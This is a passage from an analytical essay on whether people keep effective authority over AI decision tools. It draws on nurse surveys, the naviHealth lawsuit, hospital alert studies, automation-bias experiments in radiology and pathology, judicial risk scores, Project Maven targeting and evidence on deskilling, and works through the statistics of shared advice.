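The union National Nurses United surveyed 2,300 of its members in early 2024, and its *Risky Business* reports that 29% could not override the software when they disagreed with how it classified patients. Much of this concerned acuity scores, which rate how much care each patient needs and which hospitals use to set staffing. A nurse who cannot change such a score may still treat the patient as she thinks best, but with fewer colleagues. The union used the survey to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, so both its questions and its members' answers were part of a campaign.

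Black Book Research, a market research firm focused on healthcare technology, surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Even if the nurses were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The firm does not share the union's stake in the dispute, and its question is more relevant, since a nurse can be allowed to override AI and still think it unwise.

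Other answers suggest why. Of the same nurses, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. About half had changed the timing of their records or the order of their care to avoid negative flags. All this makes disagreeing with the software slower and more visible, though still allowed, and some nurses will save it for cases that seem worth the trouble.

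### The naviHealth target

The clearest allegation that an employer penalised deviation comes from US health insurance. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against the company, the software compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients and produces a length of stay and a target discharge date.

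The complaint alleges that the company set employees a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the projected days, and that it disciplined and fired those who deviated, whether or not a patient needed more care. The allegation rests on an investigation by the news outlet STAT. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the 2023 target to naviHealth's internal documents.

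How much authority such a target leaves an employee depends on whether it applies to each patient or to an average. For one patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the employee would have no real say. An average gives her some room. If she handles ten patients with projected stays of 20 days each, the total is 200 days, and the target allows two more. She can give one patient an extra week only if she takes a total of at least five days from the other nine. She would then influence which patients get the care, but the model would still determine the total almost exactly.

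UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that owns naviHealth, told Becker's Payer Issues that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Optum describes nH Predict as a guide that helps care providers and families plan a recovery. Optum's account could be true even if the alleged target existed, since physicians might have signed denials in cases prepared by employees under pressure to meet the projection. It could also be true if physicians examined every case and often disagreed with the model.

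The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. A physical therapist noted at the time that he was weak and had reduced mobility. The company rejected his family's appeal, and the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

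The "90% error rate" that the plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict, often repeated in news reports, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but they cite a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on public marketplaces. In private Medicare plans, the kind Lokken had, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Successful appeals show that many denials were wrong, but not how often denials were wrong among people who never appealed, or whether the model or a person made the mistake.

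In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the plaintiffs to pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke contract terms about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on nH Predict and performance and pay records for the employees and medical directors who handled these claims. Becker's Payer Issues reported that the order excluded the source code. By late October 2026 the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

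### Automatic calls for help in 11 hospitals

The best case for bypassing people comes from hospitals too. Many have a rapid response team, trained in critical care, that comes to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. Usually a ward nurse or doctor has to call the team. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* traces most failures of this arrangement to its dependence on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. They may be busy elsewhere or may not have noticed the change.

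RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, automated alerts to its rapid response teams so that they don't depend on staff deciding to send them. The group uses Epic's deterioration score, which is recalculated every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record. Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that a score above 60 sends an alert straight to the team's phones. Rules suppress the alert for patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who have set off a similar alert in the previous six hours. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

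The researchers compared high-risk patients treated before the change with those treated after it, 23,132 in all. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The team was called in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show by itself that the alerts saved these lives, because other things may have changed in the meantime. The later patients seem to have been somewhat less ill to begin with, since the odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk. An 18% fall in the odds would bring deaths from 23.1% down to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer per 1,000 patients, while the team was called to about 122 more patients per 1,000. That would be one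 life saved for fewer than four extra calls, which seems too large an effect for the calls alone to explain, even allowing for patients whom the team would have seen anyway but now reached sooner.

Patients who scored just below 60 are a useful comparison group because they were in the same hospitals in the same years, under staff with the same training, but did not trigger the automatic call. If their death rate fell by 1.5 percentage points while the rate above the threshold fell by 4.5, the difference of 3 points would be a better estimate of the call's effect. If both rates fell equally, training or a general improvement in care would be the more likely cause. The fall among high-risk patients alone does not show which explanation is right, and Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit the whole package, including staff education and alerts in the patient record. Xi (2026), in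 *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly describes an association, whereas Pennic writes that the study "proved" the effect.

Even if the calls account for only part of the benefit, this bypass was a reasonable risk because of how it was designed. The software took over the decision to summon the team, but the specialists who came still examined the patient and decided on any treatment, so a false alarm led only to an unnecessary visit. Nurses and doctors could also still call the team about patients with low scores, so the software could add calls but not block any that the staff wanted to make. Under the alleged naviHealth target, by contrast, a model error could take away care that a patient's doctor had prescribed.

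Other hospitals have had good results while leaving this decision with the ward. At Stanford, the same Epic score alerted the patient's nurse and physician when it reached 65, and the two then met to work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* links this process to a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac or respiratory arrests. The two results are hard to compare because Stanford counted a call to the team as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey it was the intended response.

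Columbia University researchers designed a different kind of warning system, called Concern, which infers a nurse's worry from how often she checks a patient and what she writes. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use such a system or not. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than either of the other two studies. The trial shows that a hospital can act sooner by making more use of nurses' judgement, but not that automatic calls are unnecessary.

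### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

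These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those for controlling power grids, sorting emergency patients or pricing health insurance. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices.

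California has a narrower rule for insurers. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health plans from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The law also bars a tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients. The law would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law governs private Medicare plans. Federal rules also require a physician or other suitable professional to review such a denial, and UnitedHealth says this happens.

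Operators with a legal right to override a system may still have an incentive to follow it. The EDPS observes that they may decline to override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Suppose a nurse doubts 20 alerts and would be right to reject 19 of them. If she follows all 20, she orders 19 needless tests, and nobody asks her to explain them. If she rejects all 20, she spares 19 patients a test, but the twentieth has sepsis, and the record shows that she rejected the alert. Following every alert is safer for her even if the 19 needless tests do more harm in total than the one delay.

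A requirement that a human decide can also be reduced to a signature. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches, at about one a second, after a system called PxDx had selected them. If this is true, a licensed physician made each decision without having time to judge the claim. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members.

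At UnitedHealth, the question is what a physician or employee risked by disagreeing with the projection. The pay and performance records that the Minnesota court ordered the company to produce might show this, but it can't be determined from a statute or job title.

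## When operators may refuse but follow the system

An employee whose job depends on agreeing with a projection has an obvious reason to agree with it. But operators also follow a system's advice when they have the time and information to refuse it and nobody would penalise them for doing so. They may then have no effective authority, even though they still have the formal authority to refuse.

### Trust that responds to evidence

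Deferring to a good adviser is often sensible. Suppose a doctor and a program both judge whether shadows on scans are tumours. The program is right on 90% of scans and the doctor on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The program alone is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of scans, and the doctor alone on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the program is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the doctor cannot tell when she is the one who is right, she does best to follow the program every time, even though this leaves her no effective authority.

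She may be more accurate than the program on some scans. Suppose she has learned to recognise a blood vessel that looks like a tumour, and she is right on 95% of scans with this feature, while the program is still right on 90%. She is now right and the program wrong on 9.5% of these scans, and the reverse is true on 4.5%. She is right in 68% of their disagreements, so she should refuse the program's advice when she disagrees with it.

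A doctor with reasonable trust in the program follows its advice on ordinary scans but rejects it when evidence on the screen contradicts it, whereas a doctor with automation bias follows it in both cases. Their records would look much the same, because most scans are ordinary and the program is usually right. Telling the two doctors apart requires examining cases in which the advice was wrong and the doctor had good reason to notice.

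People also defer to other people in this way. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment on such deference comes from breast imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced it, but the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were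 wrong. The radiologists rated the following shares of mammograms correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

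The gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare accuracy with right suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have rated 60% of the images correctly. Right suggestions would then have raised her accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The experiment can't show how the 60-point gap divides, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram.

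Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. It isn't clear which way these differences distort the result. People might miss rarer errors more easily because they have fewer chances to become suspicious, but a radiologist with a real patient may look harder. The experiment is good evidence that trained people, some of them very experienced, will adopt a wrong rating even with the image in front of them, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in everyday screening.

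A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real commercial product and also recorded what readers did without it. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms unaided, then examined the same images six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images.

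The damage came from omission errors, and false alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39% with its help and 21% on their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious in it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three marks. The highest score on any mark was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers even as the marks drew their attention. Because the researchers had deliberately filled the test with the software's mistakes, the size of the fall is a poor guide to ordinary screening.

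### When radiologists gave way

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, recorded how strong radiologists' own suspicions were before they saw the software's assessment. The test used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists shared the first reading of each image and a third did the second reading, initially without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

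The software mostly led the radiologists to drop suspicions of cancer. Across the two readings, they dropped 168 and added only six. Of the 168, 161 concerned images they had placed in BI-RADS category 3, the borderline category, and only seven concerned images in the two higher categories. They also changed their minds less often when they had seen several different signs of cancer. This is how reasonable trust should look, since the radiologists deferred to the software mainly when their own evidence was weak.

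The results were still mixed. Of the 161 borderline suspicions the radiologists dropped, 107 concerned healthy women and 54 concerned women with cancer. After they had discussed every image that either reading had flagged, the use of AI spared 71 healthy women a recall but led to 23 fewer detected cancers. An earlier study had matched the software's threshold to ordinary screening, in which very few women have cancer. A reassuring result was therefore less reliable in this group, where half the women had cancer, and the radiologists did not know the proportion. The same level of trust in a system can be justified in one setting and mislead operators in another.

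Other studies disagree on how far experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers. But each group made only 30 such readings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

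AI support can still improve screening overall. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers discovered between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Even if the radiologists missed some cancers because the software had missed them, it helped them find more cancers than it made them miss. A hospital could therefore have good reason to introduce such a system even if its radiologists sometimes defer to it wrongly.

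### Overturned judgements in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar experiment with pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. The 28 participants, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells come from the tumour.

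Each participant first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since one common DNA sequencing method requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant switched to the model's side of 25%. Correct advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these, while wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, or 7% of all 560 estimates.

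The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the advice was right or the pathologist's first estimate was wrong, so it isn't the chance that a pathologist gives in to wrong advice. If pathologists received wrong advice after a correct first estimate in 150 of the 560 cases, for example, they would have given way in 25% of those. For the same reason, comparing the 7% with the mammography results can't show that pathologists are more independent than radiologists.

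Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the model. A person who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided. The same applies to the 29 improvements.

The advice made the estimates more accurate overall. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But the advice also moved more estimates across the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one. Which effect matters more depends on how the laboratory uses the estimates.

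To measure the pull of the advice, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The participant's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The pathologists thus kept slightly more than half of the influence over the number. The countdown shifted the balance:

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
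| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Time pressure therefore did not make overturned judgements more frequent, but the errors in those cases were larger. Participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, which may explain the larger errors, since it would move them further towards a wrong number. A separate test also found that participants relied on the advice significantly more under the countdown. The increase in error size is less certain, because it rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so widely within each set that chance could easily produce a difference of eight points.

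Participants with more years of experience relied on the model less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who were most confident when using the AI relied on its advice most. Participants were also more confident on average with the AI than without it. An operator's confidence after seeing advice is therefore a poor sign that she has checked it.

Training people to use AI does not reliably protect them either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult language model suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

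### Judges who refuse the score

Rosbach and colleagues also remarked that their pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Refusal is even more common in the courts. Many American judges see a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial or how to sentence them. The score predicts outcomes such as a missed court date or another arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and found that judges often overrode them and that the scores had little effect on decisions. They found no sign of general over-reliance.

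The strongest evidence is a randomised field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they might have made most of those decisions anyway. The comparison with cases decided without the score is more informative, and it found no significant difference in how often judges' decisions were wrongly lenient or wrongly harsh.

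The judges' independence was probably useful in this setting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which found that the recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges were, mostly because the system recommended cash bail too readily. A judge who always followed the system would have required cash bail from more people who posed no danger.

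Judges have reasons to refuse that radiologists lack. A radiologist and a mammography program look at the same image and answer the same question. A judge may know things that a risk score leaves out, and in sentencing she must also consider punishment and deterrence, which a prediction of future crime can't settle. The scores are also not very accurate. The review reports AUROC values of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial instruments, where 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

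Operators who often refuse a system's advice do not necessarily make better decisions. Angelova and colleagues, whose work is also covered in the review, compared 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones. Details in the case files that the algorithm had not used helped explain the better judges' decisions. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. Both groups had effective authority, but only the better judges used it to add relevant information.

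Overrides can also introduce prejudice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from sentencing recommendations correlated with a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race. Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The score's influence declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were growing more dependent on it.

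Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a trial summarised by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial did not test either explanation. A newer model might be easier to use well.

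Whether operators follow or refuse the system's advice depends heavily on the task. They seem to defer most when they doubt their own reading of the situation and the system directly answers the question they face. Time pressure makes them defer more, which is most concerning when they are selecting military targets.

### Maven and the pace of targeting

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone video, satellite images and other surveillance data. Its algorithms detect objects such as vehicles, and the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the company Palantir, combines the data for the people who choose targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the programme, said that more than 179 data feeds now flow into it. The system could process about 1,000 targets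 a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 afterwards.

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires weapons with full or partial autonomy to leave the people in charge an appropriate degree of judgement about using force. These statements describe formal authority, and they could be accurate even if the people involved have no real opportunity to disagree with the system.

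Manson's account of one army artillery targeter suggests how that might happen. He was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. Later he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the machine had selected them. His trust may have been reasonable if he had checked many earlier detections and found them sound. But he could hardly have spotted a bad detection without knowing what it was based on.

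The targeter may also have clicked well before any decision to fire. According to GZERO Media, AI speeds up the steps that come before a strike is authorised, so a commander may still review the targets the targeter accepted. The protection this gives depends on whether the commander examines the original evidence. If he sees only a list of accepted targets, he may assume that someone checked them when nobody did.

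The figure of 5,000 targets a day measures capacity, not strikes, and leaves out staffing, so it does not by itself show that people check targets too quickly. Suppose each target takes one person ten minutes to examine. A thousand targets would then keep about 14 people busy for a 12-hour shift, and 5,000 would require about 70. With 70 suitable people, the military could examine each target as carefully as before, but if it still had 14, each target would get about two minutes.

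Witnesses raised the same concern at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

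This testimony explains how approval could become a formality, but not how often it does. A decision that takes minutes instead of hours may be careless, or the software may have shortened the search without reducing the time for judgement. To tell which, investigators would need to know how long operators spent on each target, what they could see, and how often they rejected proposals that later proved wrong.

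### Civilian harm after Maven's arrival

In November 2026, the journalist Namir Shabibi worked with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, to publish an analysis of Maven's early use. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's finding that the US military introduced Maven to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, earlier than the public had known. Because the military keeps secret which strikes the algorithms aided, the analysis cannot separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, and instead relates civilian harm to the period in which Maven arrived. It found that harm increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

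The finding fairly challenges the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the additional harm. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and more strikes can kill more civilians even if each is as accurate as before. The official who led Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. The Intercept ran the analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which gets the order of events right but suggests that one caused the other.

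Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better documented. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers going home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

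If this account is right, the men might have driven away unharmed had the software not detected them. The software would then have influenced the outcome, but not necessarily bypassed the commander's judgement. He may have examined the images himself and made the same mistake he would have made had a human observer pointed out the vehicle. Or he may have taken the detection as a sign that the vehicle was hostile and ordered the attack without forming his own view. The account does not establish which happened, or whether the software had identified anything more than a vehicle.

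For most strikes, the public knows even less. It cannot tell whether Maven detected the target, what else the operators knew, or whether anyone had doubts. It cannot learn these things from official assurances that a human decided, or from a rise in civilian deaths.

### When the skill to disagree fades

An operator can refuse bad advice only if she can recognise it. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. The first direct evidence on this from AI in medicine came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen in real time.

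Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without it in the three months afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a severe one.

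The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and there was no comparison group of centres that went without it, so the decline could have other causes. Sánchez lists changes over time, differences between the patients and seasonal variation. The researchers adjusted for some differences, including patients' age and sex, and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI. But they could not adjust for anything they did not record, such as tiredness from a heavier workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers wrote only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection.

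A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first.

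The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a true reduction of about 20% would be consistent with both. The Polish estimate is a 31% reduction in the odds of detection, with a range from 11% to 47%. For experienced doctors in Norway, the range runs from a 24% reduction to a 12% increase.

The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and much of the benefit of AI in an earlier trial came from small adenomas. If doctors had become worse only at spotting the tiniest growths, the Norwegian figures would not show it. Timing may also matter, because the Polish centres were still using AI for other patients when the doctors performed the later unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen might have a temporary lapse of attention in procedures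 without the software, rather than a lasting loss of skill, and watch closely again once it is gone for good.

If skill does decline, an operator's refusals become less likely to be correct. The doctor in the earlier example was right about 95% of scans with the misleading blood vessel, while the program was right about 90%. She was right in 68% of their disagreements, so insisting on her own view was the better policy. Suppose that, after years of letting the program do most of the work, she is right about only 85% of such scans. She is then right in only 39% of the disagreements, and following the program becomes the better policy even for the scans she used to judge more accurately than it did.

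If she notices the decline, she will rightly refuse less often. The pathologists with less experience or less confidence in their unaided estimates did rely more on the advice. If she doesn't notice and refuses as often as before, most of her refusals will be mistakes. The decline is hard to notice in work like colonoscopy, because when a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient goes home with a normal result, and any cancer may take years to appear.

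## How shared advice makes operators decide alike

Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first missed, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. Like the pilot and dispatcher who start from one computer-generated route, two colleagues who use the same software may come to notice and miss the same things, even if neither knows what the other decided.

Homogenisation occurs when shared advice makes different operators' decisions on the same cases more alike. Matching overall rates are not enough to show it, because two radiologists can each recall 5% of the same group of women without recalling any of the same women. The term also excludes similarity caused by common training or a new guideline.

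### Agreement and shared mistakes

Agreement between operators is how often they make the same decision on the same case. Agreement with the system, which is easily confused with it, is how often an operator's decision matches the advice. Neither measures whether operators have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

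In the invented example below, two doctors judge six scans, first alone and later with a system's advice. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Scan | Truth | Doctor A alone | Doctor B alone | Advice | Both doctors with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour | Tumour | **Clear** | Tumour | Tumour |
| 2 | Clear | **Tumour** | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 3 | Tumour | **Clear** | Tumour | **Clear** | **Clear** |
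| 4 | Clear | Clear | **Tumour** | **Tumour** | **Tumour** |
| 5 | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 6 | Tumour | **Clear** | **Clear** | Tumour | **Clear** |

The doctors agree on two scans when they work alone and on all six with advice. They agree on scans 1 and 2 because the advice corrected one of them, and on scans 3 and 4 because it misled one of them. Each doctor is right about three scans in both rounds, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would see no change, and one that tracked only agreement would see an improvement. But both doctors are wrong on three scans with advice, up from one without it. If their errors were independent at this rate, both would be wrong on a quarter of the scans on average, or 1.5 out of six.

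On scan 6 the doctors agree with each other but not with the system, and they share a mistake that it did not cause. If the system had also advised "clear", their final answers would have looked exactly like a copied error. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a paper on modelling organisations of people and AI agents, notes that a record of first judgements reveals whether doctors copied an error, which their final decisions can conceal.

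People often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that this works only if the individuals do better than chance. Even then, a second matching answer is weaker evidence if both people got their answers from the same source.

### The arithmetic of shared advice

Suppose several pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same image. Pathologist *i* would arrive at *x*ᵢ alone, the system displays *a*, and everyone gives the advice the same weight *w*. The earlier formula for the weight of advice then gives

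final estimate = (1 − *w*)*x*ᵢ + *wa*.

Assume that the pathologists' own errors average zero, are independent of one another and have variance *s*². Variance is the average squared error, so *s* is the typical size of an error. The system's error also averages zero, is independent of theirs and has variance *t*². Four results follow:

- Everyone adds the same term *wa*, which cancels out in a comparison between two pathologists. The variance between them on one image therefore falls from *s*² to (1 − *w*)²*s*².
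- Each final error combines a share 1 − *w* of the pathologist's own error with a share *w* of the system's, so its variance is (1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*².
- Two pathologists have only the system's part in common, so the correlation between their errors is *w*²*t*² / ((1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*²).
- In the average of *n* pathologists' estimates, their own errors partly cancel but the system's error does not. The variance of the average's error is (1 − *w*)²*s*²/*n* + *w*²*t*².

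The variance between the pathologists does not depend on *t*. If they give bad advice as much weight as good advice, they converge just as much when the advice is bad, so greater agreement is not evidence that the advice helped.

With a typical error of 10 percentage points for each pathologist and 6 for the system, the formulas give these results:

| Weight of advice | Typical error of one pathologist | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average of ten |
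|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 0.76 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |

A weight of 0.5 is close to what Rosbach and colleagues measured among real pathologists. At that weight, each person's typical error falls from 10 points to 5.8, but the typical error of ten people's average rises slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. The advice cuts the part of the average's variance that comes from the pathologists' own errors from 10 to 2.5, but it adds 9 from the system's error. Adding more pathologists would not reduce the system's part, so the typical error of their average would never fall below 3 points.

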